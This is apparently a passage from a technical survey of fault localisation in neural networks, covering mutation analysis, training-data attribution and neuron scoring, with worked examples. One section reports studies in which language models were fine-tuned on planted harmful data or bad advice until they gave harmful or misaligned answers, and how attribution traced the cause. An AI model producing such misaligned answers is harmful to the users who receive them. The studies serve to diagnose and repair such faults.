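A mutation is an intervention, because deepmufl changes a part of the network and observes the result. This makes it stronger evidence than a symptom that happened to appear during training, but the intervention is crude. The weights of a trained network have adjusted to each other and to the activation functions around them. Swapping one function afterwards produces a network that no training run would have produced, and it can perform better or worse than the properly corrected program. In the triangle example, the softmax mutants answer five of the six test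 cases correctly, while the network retrained after the programmer made the same change answers four. A difference of one test case is too small to mean much, but the programmer will use the retrained network, not the mutant.

Ghanbari and colleagues accept this, and say that a model must be retrained even if one of the mutations is the fix. They think the mutations don't have to resemble real mistakes, since the aim is to break the model somewhere and see which test results change. This fits Metallaxis better than MUSE. MUSE gives higher scores for repairs, so it can fail completely when no mutation comes close to the right one, as the middle-of-three example shows.

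Repairs are also weaker evidence in a classifier than in an ordinary program. A random change to a program that returns a number rarely makes it return the correct one. In Moon and colleagues' 14 faulty programs, mutating a correct statement made an average of 0.7 failing tests pass, against 12.9 for the faulty statement. In a network with two possible answers, any change that flips the answer on a failing input also corrects it. MUSE may have done best on neural networks, after coming last on Java programs, because there were many more repairs to count. A layer can also score well because the network's answers are sensitive to changes in it. In the triangle network, halving the weights of one output neuron corrects two failing tests and breaks only one, though nobody would adopt it as a fix. Layer 2 would have ranked first without the softmax mutants.

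A researcher could distinguish a sensitive layer from a faulty one by planting the same fault in different layers of the same network and checking whether the layer with the fault ranks first each time. Retraining each mutant would be a more direct test but would take a lot of compute. Humbatova and colleagues did something close to this when searching for alternative fixes. They trained each changed version of a faulty program ten times to average out the randomness of training, but their comparison did not include deepmufl.

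Mutating before training would also widen the range of faults. Ghanbari and colleagues decided against building deepmufl on DeepCrime, a tool that plants mistakes modelled on real ones in the training program, because retraining takes time and introduces randomness. Kim and colleagues point out that mutations made after training are not based on real faults, and cite earlier evidence that they are less sensitive to changes in the quality of a test set.

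Later work has focused on the mutants. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) groups neurons and mutants to speed up the analysis. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) examines whether mutants resemble real faults. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) selects mutants by quality, and *TensorMutation* (2026) replaces hand-written changes to the weights with learned ones. With more realistic mutants, a failing test that passes after a mutation would be more informative, but a correct layer that is sensitive to mutation could still rank above the faulty one.

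## Tracing failures to training examples

A network can fail because of its training data even when its program is correct, for example when many photographs of cats are labeled "dog". To find out whether a training example contributed to a failure, an engineer can ask how the output would change if the network were retrained with that example removed, its weight in the loss changed, or its label corrected.

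Retraining the model without a training example directly measures that example's effect on a failure, but doing this for every example takes one run each, or 50,000 runs for CIFAR-10. Data attribution methods estimate these effects with far less training. For a chosen output, they give each training example a score that can be used as a suspiciousness score.

### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses influence functions, a technique from statistics, to trace a model's predictions to its training examples. An influence function estimates how the trained weights would change if one example counted slightly more in the loss. Koh and Liang use this estimate to predict the effect of removing the example.

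Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on example *z* for a network with weights θ, let *R*(θ) be the average loss over *n* training examples, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise *R*. Now add a small extra amount ε × *L*(*z*, θ) to *R*. At the new minimum, θ_ε, the gradient is zero:

∇*R*(θ_ε) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ_ε) = 0.

The gradient of *R* was zero at θ̂, so near θ̂ it is approximately *H*(θ_ε − θ̂). *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

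θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

Removing *z* takes its share, *L*/*n*, out of the average, so ε = −1/*n*. By the chain rule, the loss on a test input then changes by approximately

(1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*z*_test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

If the result is negative, removing the example should reduce the test loss, so the example is harmful for that input. Relabelling *z* as *z̃* moves the weights by −(1/*n*)*H*⁻¹(∇*L*(*z̃*, θ̂) − ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)).

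The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so there is only one minimum and *H* has an inverse. It also assumes that the effect of removing an example can be estimated from the effect of a tiny change in that example's weight. Koh and Liang checked the formula on MNIST with logistic regression, a model without hidden layers that meets the first two assumptions. For a misclassified test image, they retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

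Deep networks break these assumptions because training often stops before reaching a minimum, and there are many minima. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which replaces *H* with an approximation that always has an inverse. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Instead, LiSSA estimates the product of *H*⁻¹ and a gradient from random samples of the data, and EK-FAC splits the matrix into manageable blocks for each layer.

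### A model with one parameter

The formula is easy to follow on a model that predicts the same number θ for every input. The training data are 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the loss on an example *x* is ½(θ − *x*)². The mean, θ̂ = 2, minimizes the training loss. The gradient for each example is θ − *x*, and the Hessian is 1.

On a test value of 1, the loss is ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5 and the gradient is 1. The gradient for the 5 is −3, so the formula predicts that removing the 5 changes the test loss by ¼ × 1 × (−3) = −0.75. That would make the loss −0.25, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. The mean of the other three numbers is 1, so the loss actually falls to 0, a change of −0.5.

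Two errors produce this result. The formula moves θ from 2 to 1.25 instead of 1 because it ignores the change in the Hessian when an example is removed. It also treats the loss as linear in θ, although the loss curve flattens as θ approaches 1. The errors partly cancel, since the same linear approximation with the correct θ would have predicted a change of −1.

### Retraining on subsets and shortcuts around it

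The datamodels method scores training examples without calculus. It trains many networks on random subsets of the data, records the output of interest for each one, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. An example's score is its coefficient in the formula. In the example above, the four numbers form six possible pairs. The three pairs without the 5 each have a mean of 1 and a test loss of 0, and the three with it each have a mean of 3 and a test loss of 2. Fitted without the penalty that normally keeps the coefficients small, the formula gives the 5 a coefficient of 2 and the others 0.

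For real networks, accurate datamodels may need tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). Data Shapley, which comes from cooperative game theory, also needs many training runs. It adds examples one at a time, retrains after each one, and averages each example's effect over all possible orders. If the model predicts 0 before it has seen any data, the 5 raises the test loss by 7.5, 2, 0.89 or 0.5, depending on whether it comes first, second, third or last. Its Shapley value is the average, 2.72.

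TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, needs only a handful of trained networks. It treats a network as a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. Statisticians have long had a good formula for removing an example from a linear classifier, and TRAK borrows it. Each gradient has as many entries as there are weights, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to shorten it to a vector φ(*z*) of *k* entries. The scores, as *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes them, are

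φ(*z*)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ*Q*.

Φ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and *Q* weights each example by one minus the probability that the network assigns to its correct label. Examples that the network confidently classifies correctly therefore get little weight.

Park and colleagues test attribution scores by adding up the scores of the examples in a random subset and comparing the total with the output of a network trained on that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the totals and the outputs over many subsets, so it is 1 when the totals rank the outputs perfectly. TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels on a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language task, and 100 to 1,000 times faster. Zhu and Cangelosi found that the linear datamodeling scores of influence functions ranged from 0.50 on MNIST to 0.43 on Food101, a set of food photographs.

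TRAK may fail to distinguish influential training examples from unrelated ones if *k* is too small relative to the number of parameters. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that shortening the gradients shrinks the scores of influential examples more than those of unrelated ones.

Trajectory methods follow the training run. TracIn takes the dot product of a training example's gradient and the test input's gradient at several points during training and adds up the results. More exact methods track how removing an update at one step would affect all later steps. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at 0 and makes one pass through the data in the order 5, 1, 1, 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. It ends at 0.64, with a test loss of 0.07. Without the update for the 5, it would end at 0.27, with a loss of 0.27. The 5 helps in this short run because it pushes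 θ up towards 1.

| Method | What it measures | Test loss that the 5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the 5 | effect of one removal at the minimum | 0.5 |
| Influence function | effect of a tiny change in weight, scaled up to a removal | 0.75 |
| Datamodel | average effect in random halves of the data | 2 |
| Data Shapley | average effect over all orders of adding examples | 2.72 |
| Replaying one short run | effect of one missing update | −0.20 |

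### From a ranking to a repair

An engineer who suspects the data can use any of these scores in the same procedure:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the loss on a failing input or on a small set of examples with verified labels.
2. Score the training examples and rank them from most to least harmful.
3. Inspect the top of the list by hand.
4. Remove the bad examples or correct their labels.
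5. Retrain with several random seeds, and test on inputs that played no part in the scoring.
6. Remove the same number of randomly chosen examples, retrain in the same way, and compare.

The last step matters because removing any data or changing the random seed changes a network. The checks on the training program should still come first. For example, in the one-output softmax classifier, every gradient is zero, so every training example has zero influence, even if its label is wrong.

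The influence formula can also be used to update the weights directly instead of retraining in step 5. Zhu and Cangelosi propose this, but they print the relabelling update with the wrong sign. If the 5 in the example should have been a 1, their version moves θ from 2 to 3. With a minus sign, the update moves θ to 1, the correct value.

### Mislabelled images

The standard test of a tracing method is whether it can find wrong labels that researchers have planted, because they know where those labels are. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the share of wrong labels varying from 5% to 40%. They set aside 5,000 correctly labelled images and ranked the training images by how much each one was estimated to harm the network's behaviour on that set.

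They measured that behaviour by the loss, the network's raw output for the correct class, and the margin by which that output exceeds the highest output for any other class. The table shows what share of the top 10% of images had wrong labels when 20% of all labels were wrong.

| Method | Loss | Output for correct class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 65% | 49% | 78% |

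Random selection found 20%, as expected. A method that compares only the network's internal representations of the images found 22%, because it ignores the labels.

Li and colleagues then removed the top 10% and retrained. Accuracy on test images rose by 3.20 percentage points with TracIn's best ranking, by 2.21 points with the best influence-function ranking, and by 1.06 points with TracIn and the loss. It fell when they removed images at random. This is good evidence that the rankings found examples that harmed the network. But the best list of 4,500 images included about 760 with correct labels, and it missed more than half of the roughly 9,000 wrong ones. The best measure also differed between the two methods, and an engineer whose data had no planted errors would have to find it by retraining.

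Zhu and Cangelosi score each training example by its self-influence, the estimated effect of the example on its own loss. This requires no trusted set. An example that conflicts with the rest of the data has a large self-influence, because the network can fit it only by adjusting to that particular example. They ranked the original MNIST training images by this score and inspected the top 20, of which 16 were wrongly labelled or ambiguous. Two of them are labelled 3 but look more like badly written 8s. The count of 16 includes both labelling mistakes and handwriting that is hard to read, which could need different repairs.

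### Unwanted behaviour in language models

In the same group's earlier paper, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three language models of 7 or 8 billion weights each on a large set of harmless examples mixed with a small number of harmful ones. The models then gave harmful answers to at least 99% of the test prompts. The researchers ranked the training examples by their estimated responsibility for these answers. Harmful examples made up 6% to 23% of the top 100 with influence functions, 11% to 27% with TracIn, and 43% to 56% with LESS, another gradient-based method.

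Their own method, RepT, found 98% to 100% of the planted examples. It compares examples by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and by the gradient at the first word of the answer. Because harmful training prompts resemble harmful test prompts, a method can find the planted examples by recognising their topic, without estimating how any particular example affected the model.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, set a harder task in which every training example was bad. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another language model rated about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 questions as misaligned.

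They then removed 20% of the training data in different ways, and retrained with 12 seeds each time. Random removal hardly changed the rate. Removing the examples with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing those with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, made no significant difference.

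The ranking therefore contained information about cause, but using it for repair achieved little, since the model still misbehaved 40% of the time. No small group of examples was responsible, because training on a random 5% of the data gave roughly the same misalignment rate as training on all of it. When half the data was good advice, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. If the harmful examples are easy to recognize from their content and the rest of the data is fine, a content filter that takes little compute may be enough.

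### Random seeds and groups of examples

Training twice on the same data gives two different networks because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so the effect of removing an example varies between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) proposes estimating how removal changes the distribution of outputs across training runs. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A score based on averages would overlook the second point, although it matters to anyone who needs consistent results.

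Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate the effect of replaying a long training run, even when the loss is not convex. This may explain why influence functions are useful for networks that violate their original assumptions. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from different seeds of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from one model are therefore a poor guide to which examples to remove when training another.

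A separate problem is that nearly all the methods estimate the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual scores. If the data contains two copies of the same wrong example, each can look unimportant because removing it leaves the other. When Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, removed sets of 0.1% to 5% of the training data from simple classifiers of images, text and sound, influence functions typically underestimated the effect.

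Their correction divides the influence of each example on the weights by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the example's share of the curvature of the loss. In the one-parameter model, each of the four examples has *h* = ¼, so the predicted movement of θ grows from 0.75 to 0.75/0.75 = 1, which is correct. The correction made predictions much more accurate in their experiments. But it still adds up individual scores, and the error bound they prove grows with the overlap between examples, so the guarantee is weaker for near-copies.

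### Do the methods disagree or answer different questions?

Attribution methods often rank training examples differently for the same network and data, and researchers usually blame approximation error. Li and colleagues argued in 2026 that many of the methods estimate different counterfactuals, so their rankings would differ even if every calculation were exact. A score depends on which output it explains, what happens to the example, and how training continues afterwards. In the table for the one-parameter model, for example, the exact effects range from −0.20 to 2.72.

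Li and colleagues tested how the choice of influence measure affects the ranking of training examples. They used logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where they could compute the effects accurately. The ranking changed significantly when they scored the raw output instead of the loss, or removed an example instead of increasing its weight. The ranking based on one further training step had almost no correlation with the ranking based on training to the new minimum.

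The quantity used to compute the scores also matters for language models. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. Scores based on the output for the answer found the wrong answers well but usually missed the bad explanations, and scores based on the loss over the explanation did the reverse.

Approximation error can be large even when researchers agree on which effect to estimate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) skipped an example in one training step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the result with the estimates of trajectory methods. Most of these methods assume training with SGD, but modern networks usually use AdamW. For GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at a learning rate of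 0.0001. For a small MNIST network, the corrected method reached a correlation of 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001, but only 0.21 at 0.001. The errors grow with the size of each step and the number of steps after the skipped example.

Debugging usually requires knowing whether retraining without the suspect examples, or with their labels corrected, would remove the failure. A method that estimates something else may still rank examples usefully, as TracIn did for mislabelled images, but only retraining can confirm that the fix works.

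### When a highly ranked example is correct

A highly ranked example has a large estimated effect on the chosen output. Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, examples with a high loss have more influence. These include mislabelled examples, but also rare or difficult ones with correct labels. Koh and Liang also found a correctly labelled training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise a test image of a 7, because the two were drawn very differently.

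Removing such an example can worsen predictions on other inputs. In the one-parameter model, the 5 is the most harmful example for a test value of 1 and has the largest self-influence. But if 5 is a genuine measurement and also appears as a test value, removing it from the training set raises the loss on that value from 4.5 to 8. A trusted set containing only 1s would not show this increase.

Influence scores also do not show what is wrong with an example. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate their training examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. They found no convincing explanation for the difference.

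If the 5 is correct, the fault may not be in the data. A model that always predicts the same number can't predict both 1 and 5 correctly. The repair is then to keep the example and give the model an input that distinguishes the two cases.

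## Scoring neurons by how their activity matches failures

If the training data cannot be corrected or retraining costs too much, an engineer can look for the source of a failure inside the trained network. DeepFault, a tool by Eniser and colleagues, does this by scoring neurons much as debuggers score lines of code. Every neuron runs on every input, so DeepFault records whether a neuron's activation exceeded a chosen threshold rather than whether the neuron ran.

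### From activations to a ranking

DeepFault takes a trained network and a set of labelled test inputs, and works in four steps:

1. Run the network on every input and mark each answer as a success or a failure.
2. For each hidden neuron, count the successes and failures on which its activation exceeds the threshold, and those on which it does not.
3. Turn the four counts into a suspiciousness score.
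4. Sort the neurons by score and take the top *k*, choosing the neuron closer to the output if two are tied.

The four counts make up the neuron's hit spectrum and add up to the number of inputs. DeepFault skips the input layer, whose values are just the pixels, and the output layer, which Eniser and colleagues regard as only summing the outputs of the layer before it. DeepFault therefore could not have found the fault in the triangle network, which was in the output layer.

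The scores come from three formulas that *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) still lists as the representative ones for ordinary software. Let *f* be the number of failures on which the neuron is active, *p* the number of successes on which it is active, and *F* and *P* the total numbers of failures and successes. Then

Tarantula = (*f*/*F*) / (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*),

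Ochiai = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*)),

D* = *f*³ / (*p* + *F* − *f*).

Eniser and colleagues set the adjustable exponent in D* to 3, a common choice. Ochiai is the formula that deepmufl applies to mutants, with active neurons in place of killed mutants.

Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 inputs wrong. Neuron A is active on 16 of the failures and 16 of the successes. Neuron B is active on only 5 failures and on no successes. The last two rows show how the counts for A might change with a different threshold.

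| Neuron | Active on failures (of 20) | Active on successes (of 80) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 204.8 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 8.3 |
| A, higher threshold | 12 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 172.8 |
| A, threshold so low that it is always active | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 100 |

Tarantula ranks B first, and the other two rank A first. Tarantula compares the share of failures that activate a neuron with the share of successes that do, so a neuron that is active on one failure and no successes gets the maximum score of 1.00. D* cubes the number of failures that activate the neuron, so it gives high scores to neurons that are active on many failures, even if they are also active on many successes. In the last row, A is active on every input, so its activity doesn't distinguish failures from successes. Tarantula gives it the neutral value of 0.5,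 but D* scores it twelve times as high as B.

Raising the threshold increases Tarantula and Ochiai scores and lowers D* scores. Eniser and colleagues call the threshold "predefined" but don't give its value, so readers can't tell how much their rankings depend on it.

Ochiai rankings also depend on the ratio of successes to failures among the test inputs. If the tester adds 720 more successes and A is active on a fifth of them, as before, its Ochiai score falls from 0.63 to 0.27. The score for B stays at 0.50, so the order reverses although neither neuron has changed. Tarantula avoids this problem because it uses the fraction of failures and the fraction of successes on which a neuron is active.

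### A neuron that only detects a hard class

Nothing so far shows that A helps cause the failures. Suppose that 32 of the 100 inputs are photographs of cats, and that the network labels half of them "dog". It misclassifies only four of the other 68 inputs. If A is active on every cat and on nothing else, it is active on 16 failures and 16 successes, which are the counts in the table.

Suppose neuron A contributes 2 to the "cat" output on every cat. On the failing cats, the "cat" output is 3 and the "dog" output is 4. On the other cats, the "cat" output is 5 and the "dog" output is 4. Silencing A lowers the "cat" output to 1 on the failing photographs, which remain wrong, and to 3 on the others, which become wrong too. It therefore corrects none of the 20 failures and creates 16 new ones. A has a high score because it detects cats and cats are hard to classify, the same confounding that makes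 harmless lines of a program look faulty.

Doubling A's contribution would correct the 16 failing cats, because any extra evidence for "cat" would. So A could be a good place for a repair. But A was scored as suspicious because it was active on the failures, and this repair would make it more active on them.

Eniser and colleagues analyse each class separately, because inputs of the same class produce similar activations. They do not compare this with analysing all classes together. In the example, it helps only with Tarantula. Among the 32 cats, A is active on all 16 failures and all 16 successes, so its Tarantula score drops to 0.5. But its Ochiai score rises from 0.63 to 0.71 and its D* score from 204.8 to 256. If the five failures that activate B are also cats, B scores 0.56 on Ochiai and 11.4 on D*, so both formulas still rank A first, even though it is active on every cat. Any other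 neuron that is always active on cats would tie with A, so ordinary cat detectors could fill the top of the list.

Splitting by class also doesn't control for other causes of difficulty. If dark photographs of cats are harder to classify than bright ones, a neuron that responds to darkness will look suspicious within the cat class.

The split also leaves less data for each score. The MNIST networks in the evaluation were at least 95% accurate on 10,000 test images, so each class had at most 50 failures on average.

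### Exciting the suspicious neurons

Because no catalogue of faulty neurons exists, Eniser and colleagues tested the ranking indirectly. They altered correctly classified images to raise the activations of the suspicious neurons. For each pixel, DeepFault averages the gradients of those neurons' activations and moves the pixel in that direction, by at most 10% of its range. If these neurons contribute to failures, the network should start to misclassify the images.

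The experiment used three fully connected MNIST networks with 18,680 to 27,420 weights and biases, and three CIFAR-10 networks with 411,434 to 1,250,858. As a baseline, the researchers excited randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers roughly as the suspicious ones were. The table gives the share of altered images that the network still classified correctly when the researchers excited ten neurons, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

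| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST 2 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST 3 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 3 | 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

On MNIST, all three formulas had a much stronger effect than random choice. On CIFAR-10, D* did not differ significantly from random. Eniser and colleagues report that Ochiai differed significantly from random on every network, but on the largest network the difference was small or reversed. With 50 neurons, the average loss on the altered images was 0.04 for Ochiai and 0.48 for random neurons, so the random neurons did more harm. Each figure for a formula is based on only 100 images, ten per class.

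Eniser and colleagues point out that D* mostly chose neurons in the early hidden layers of the largest CIFAR-10 network, and that these neurons have less influence on the final decision. The hard-class problem suggests another possible reason. D* favours neurons that are active on every image of a class, so if DeepFault excites them in other images of that class, it may strengthen the right answer. That would explain why the networks classified the D* images correctly slightly more often than the random ones, but nobody seems to have tested it.

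Eniser and colleagues conclude from these results that the weights of the suspicious neurons are insufficiently trained, but the experiment doesn't support that. It starts from images the network got right and uses the original failures only for scoring. It shows that exciting these neurons can cause errors, and that they have more influence than random neurons in the same layers. Exciting a well-trained cat detector would also cause errors on a photograph of a ship. To find out whether a neuron contributed to the original failures, a researcher has to apply the removal test to it on the failing inputs, as causal attribution methods do.

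### Scoring paths through the network

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that DeepFault evaluates each neuron separately, though an error in one neuron spreads to later neurons. They also call its threshold arbitrary. Their method looks for a chain of suspicious neurons through all the layers.

The method first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to find which neurons mattered for each answer. This technique distributes the output for the chosen class backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 5 and received 6 from one neuron and 4 from another, those two get relevances of 3 and 2. In each layer, the method then selects the smallest group of neurons whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the output and calls them critical for that input.

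The method builds the hit spectrum only from critical neurons and uses a threshold of 0, which suits ReLU. It scores these neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel and selects the top *k* in each layer. Barinel is *f*/(*f* + *p*), which deepmufl calls SBI. If every neuron has the same totals *F* and *P*, Barinel ranks neurons in the same order as Tarantula, so it adds no new information to DeepFault.

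Read literally, the published algorithm wrongly counts a correctly classified input as a failure for every neuron that was not critical on it. If the code does the same, the counts are distorted.

Hashemifar and colleagues also changed how they alter the images. Trying to excite many neurons at once can fail because a change that raises one neuron's activity may lower another's. Their multi-stage version works through the layers in order. At each layer, it rewards activity in the suspicious neurons in that layer and all earlier ones, and penalises large differences between layers.

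They reran DeepFault on the same six architectures and compared it with the path method. The table shows the share of altered images still classified correctly, with Tarantula and *k* = 10.

| Network | DeepFault, rerun | Paths, single-stage | Paths, multi-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 57% | 82% | 34% |
| MNIST 2 | 72% | 68% | 35% |
| MNIST 3 | 80% | 74% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 42% | 60% | 31% |
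| CIFAR-10 2 | 63% | 47% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 3 | 93% | 56% | 41% |

The multi-stage version had the strongest effect on every network. However, both versions of the path method excite neurons chosen by the same scoring, so the gap between the last two columns must come from how they alter the images. With single-stage alteration, the path method beat DeepFault on four networks and lost on two. The multi-stage images also differed more from the originals. On MNIST with *k* = 10, the total change in pixel values was more than twice that of DeepFault. The study has no random-neuron baseline, so some of the effect may come from larger changes to the images rather than the choice of neurons.

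The main result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for the path method with Tarantula, against 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. This rate is the share of misclassified altered images that activated the flagged neurons, averaged over the networks and values of *k*. It does not measure how often the network failed. DeepFault with Ochiai scored 100% on the largest CIFAR-10 network, even though that network classified more than 99% of the altered images correctly.

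The rerun is also a replication of DeepFault, and it found a much weaker effect. On the third MNIST network, Tarantula left 13% of the images correctly classified in the original study and 80% in the rerun. The cause is unclear, but the rerun used thousands of images per network instead of 100, and the threshold may have differed. An independent check would help, since the developers of a competing method ran the replication. Humbatova and colleagues' comparison doesn't provide one, because it covers only tools that examine the training program.

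### Other kinds of network

*ArchRepair* (2021) criticises DeepFault for considering only single neurons in a fixed architecture. It looks instead for a vulnerable block of layers whose structure and weights it can repair together. *PAFL* deals with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state between steps. Because this state keeps changing, one hit spectrum per neuron doesn't capture it. According to Hashemifar and colleagues, PAFL converts the network into a probabilistic automaton, a set of states with a probability for each move between them, and scores short sequences of moves.

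*SpectAcle*, by Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, addresses a related problem in networks that control physical systems. A safety violation in these systems can result from a series of control decisions rather than a single wrong output, so the method traces the violation back through the series.

### Keeping the strength of the activation

Counting neurons as on or off treats an activation just above the threshold the same as one a hundred times larger. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) uses no threshold. It works on a vision transformer, an image classifier built like the transformers behind current language models, whose 12 blocks each contain a feed-forward layer of 3,072 neurons.

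The score multiplies two quantities, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. One is the neuron's average activation on the misclassified images. The other measures how differently the neuron varies on correct and misclassified images:

|Σⱼ |*C*ᵢⱼ(correct)| − Σⱼ |*C*ᵢⱼ(misclassified)||,

where *C*ᵢⱼ is the covariance between neurons *i* and *j*, which measures how far they rise and fall together. A neuron needs both a high average activation and a change in its variation to score well. The outer absolute value means that a neuron that varies less on failures can score the same as one that varies more.

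These statistics need enough data to be reliable, but each of the 18 benchmarks had only 14 to 56 misclassified images for computing a repair. With 14 images, even unrelated neurons will usually show some covariance by chance, and the formula adds up 3,072 such values for every neuron.

Ishimoto and colleagues' method, RepTran, combines the neuron score with the score that Arachne gives to individual weights, then searches for better values for the selected weights. It repaired 74.7% of the targeted errors on average, against 17.1% for the original Arachne. They also modified Arachne to select any number of weights, and RepTran had higher repair rates at every number they tried. This second comparison is closer to a test of the neuron score, and it is better evidence than excited neurons because it measures whether failures go away. But average activation on failures has the same weakness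 as the hit spectrum, since a neuron that detects a hard class will be very active on that class's failures.

*A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) uses gradients instead of counts to find "buggy neurons" in language models that generate code. It multiplies the input to a neuron by a gradient to estimate how much the neuron contributed to a failure. The score is therefore tied to the failing output, not only to the activity that accompanied it, but a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change.

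### Neurons that predict wrong answers

*H-Neurons* (2025) uses a similar method on language models to find neurons whose activity predicts a hallucination, a fluent but false answer. It trains a simple classifier on the activity of all the feed-forward neurons, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, typically fewer than 0.1%, are the candidates. The paper calls the link between these neurons and hallucinations a "predictive correlation" and treats causation as a separate question that must be tested by intervention.

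In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether such neurons predict errors on other subjects. They used five language models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 1,000 questions from each of six areas, including law, finance and science. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the size of its outgoing weights, so a neuron with little influence on later layers counts for little.

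Vaddi and Vaddi measured performance by the probability that the classifier gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.783 on questions from the same area and 0.563 on questions from other areas. They conclude that different neurons are involved in hallucination in different areas. The cat example suggests another explanation that also fits these results, which is that the classifier partly learned which questions in an area are hard, and this didn't help it in other areas.

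The lists of neurons were also unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier with a different random seed, the neurons selected by both versions made up on average 47% of all those selected by either. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) offers an explanation. Many neurons carry almost the same signal, and the penalty makes the classifier keep only a few from each correlated group. The neurons it drops may predict errors nearly as well, so a neuron missing from the list may still contribute to the errors. The same applies to DeepFault's top *k* whenever neurons have similar hit spectra.

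## Testing neurons by intervention

A hit spectrum records how often a neuron was active when the network failed. An intervention sets the neuron to a chosen value and reruns the network. Silencing a neuron can cause failures even if the network usually succeeds when that neuron is inactive. Neuron A, the cat detector from the hard-class example, is inactive on 68 of the 100 inputs, and the network gets 4 of those (6%) wrong. If an engineer silences A on all 100 inputs, the network gets the same 4 wrong and also all 32 cats, for an error rate of 36%.

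### The network as a causal model

Causal inference has a notation for this difference. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function of other variables, plus outside variables that the model does not explain. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun et al., 2022) treats a neural network as such a model. Each neuron is a variable, its function is the weighted sum followed by the activation function, and the outside variables determine the inputs. Researchers know these functions exactly in a trained network, whereas they have to guess them when studying a disease.

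The do-operator describes an intervention. *Differentiable Causal Backdoor Discovery* (2020), whose "backdoor" is a term from causal inference and has nothing to do with attacks on networks, defines do(*x* = β) in two steps. First delete the function that normally computes *x*, then put β wherever *x* feeds into other variables. In the cat example,

P(failure | A = 0) = 6%, but P(failure | do(A = 0)) = 36%.

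The first figure is low because the photographs without cats are easy. The intervention removes this confounding because the photograph no longer determines whether A is active.

### How CARE ranks neurons

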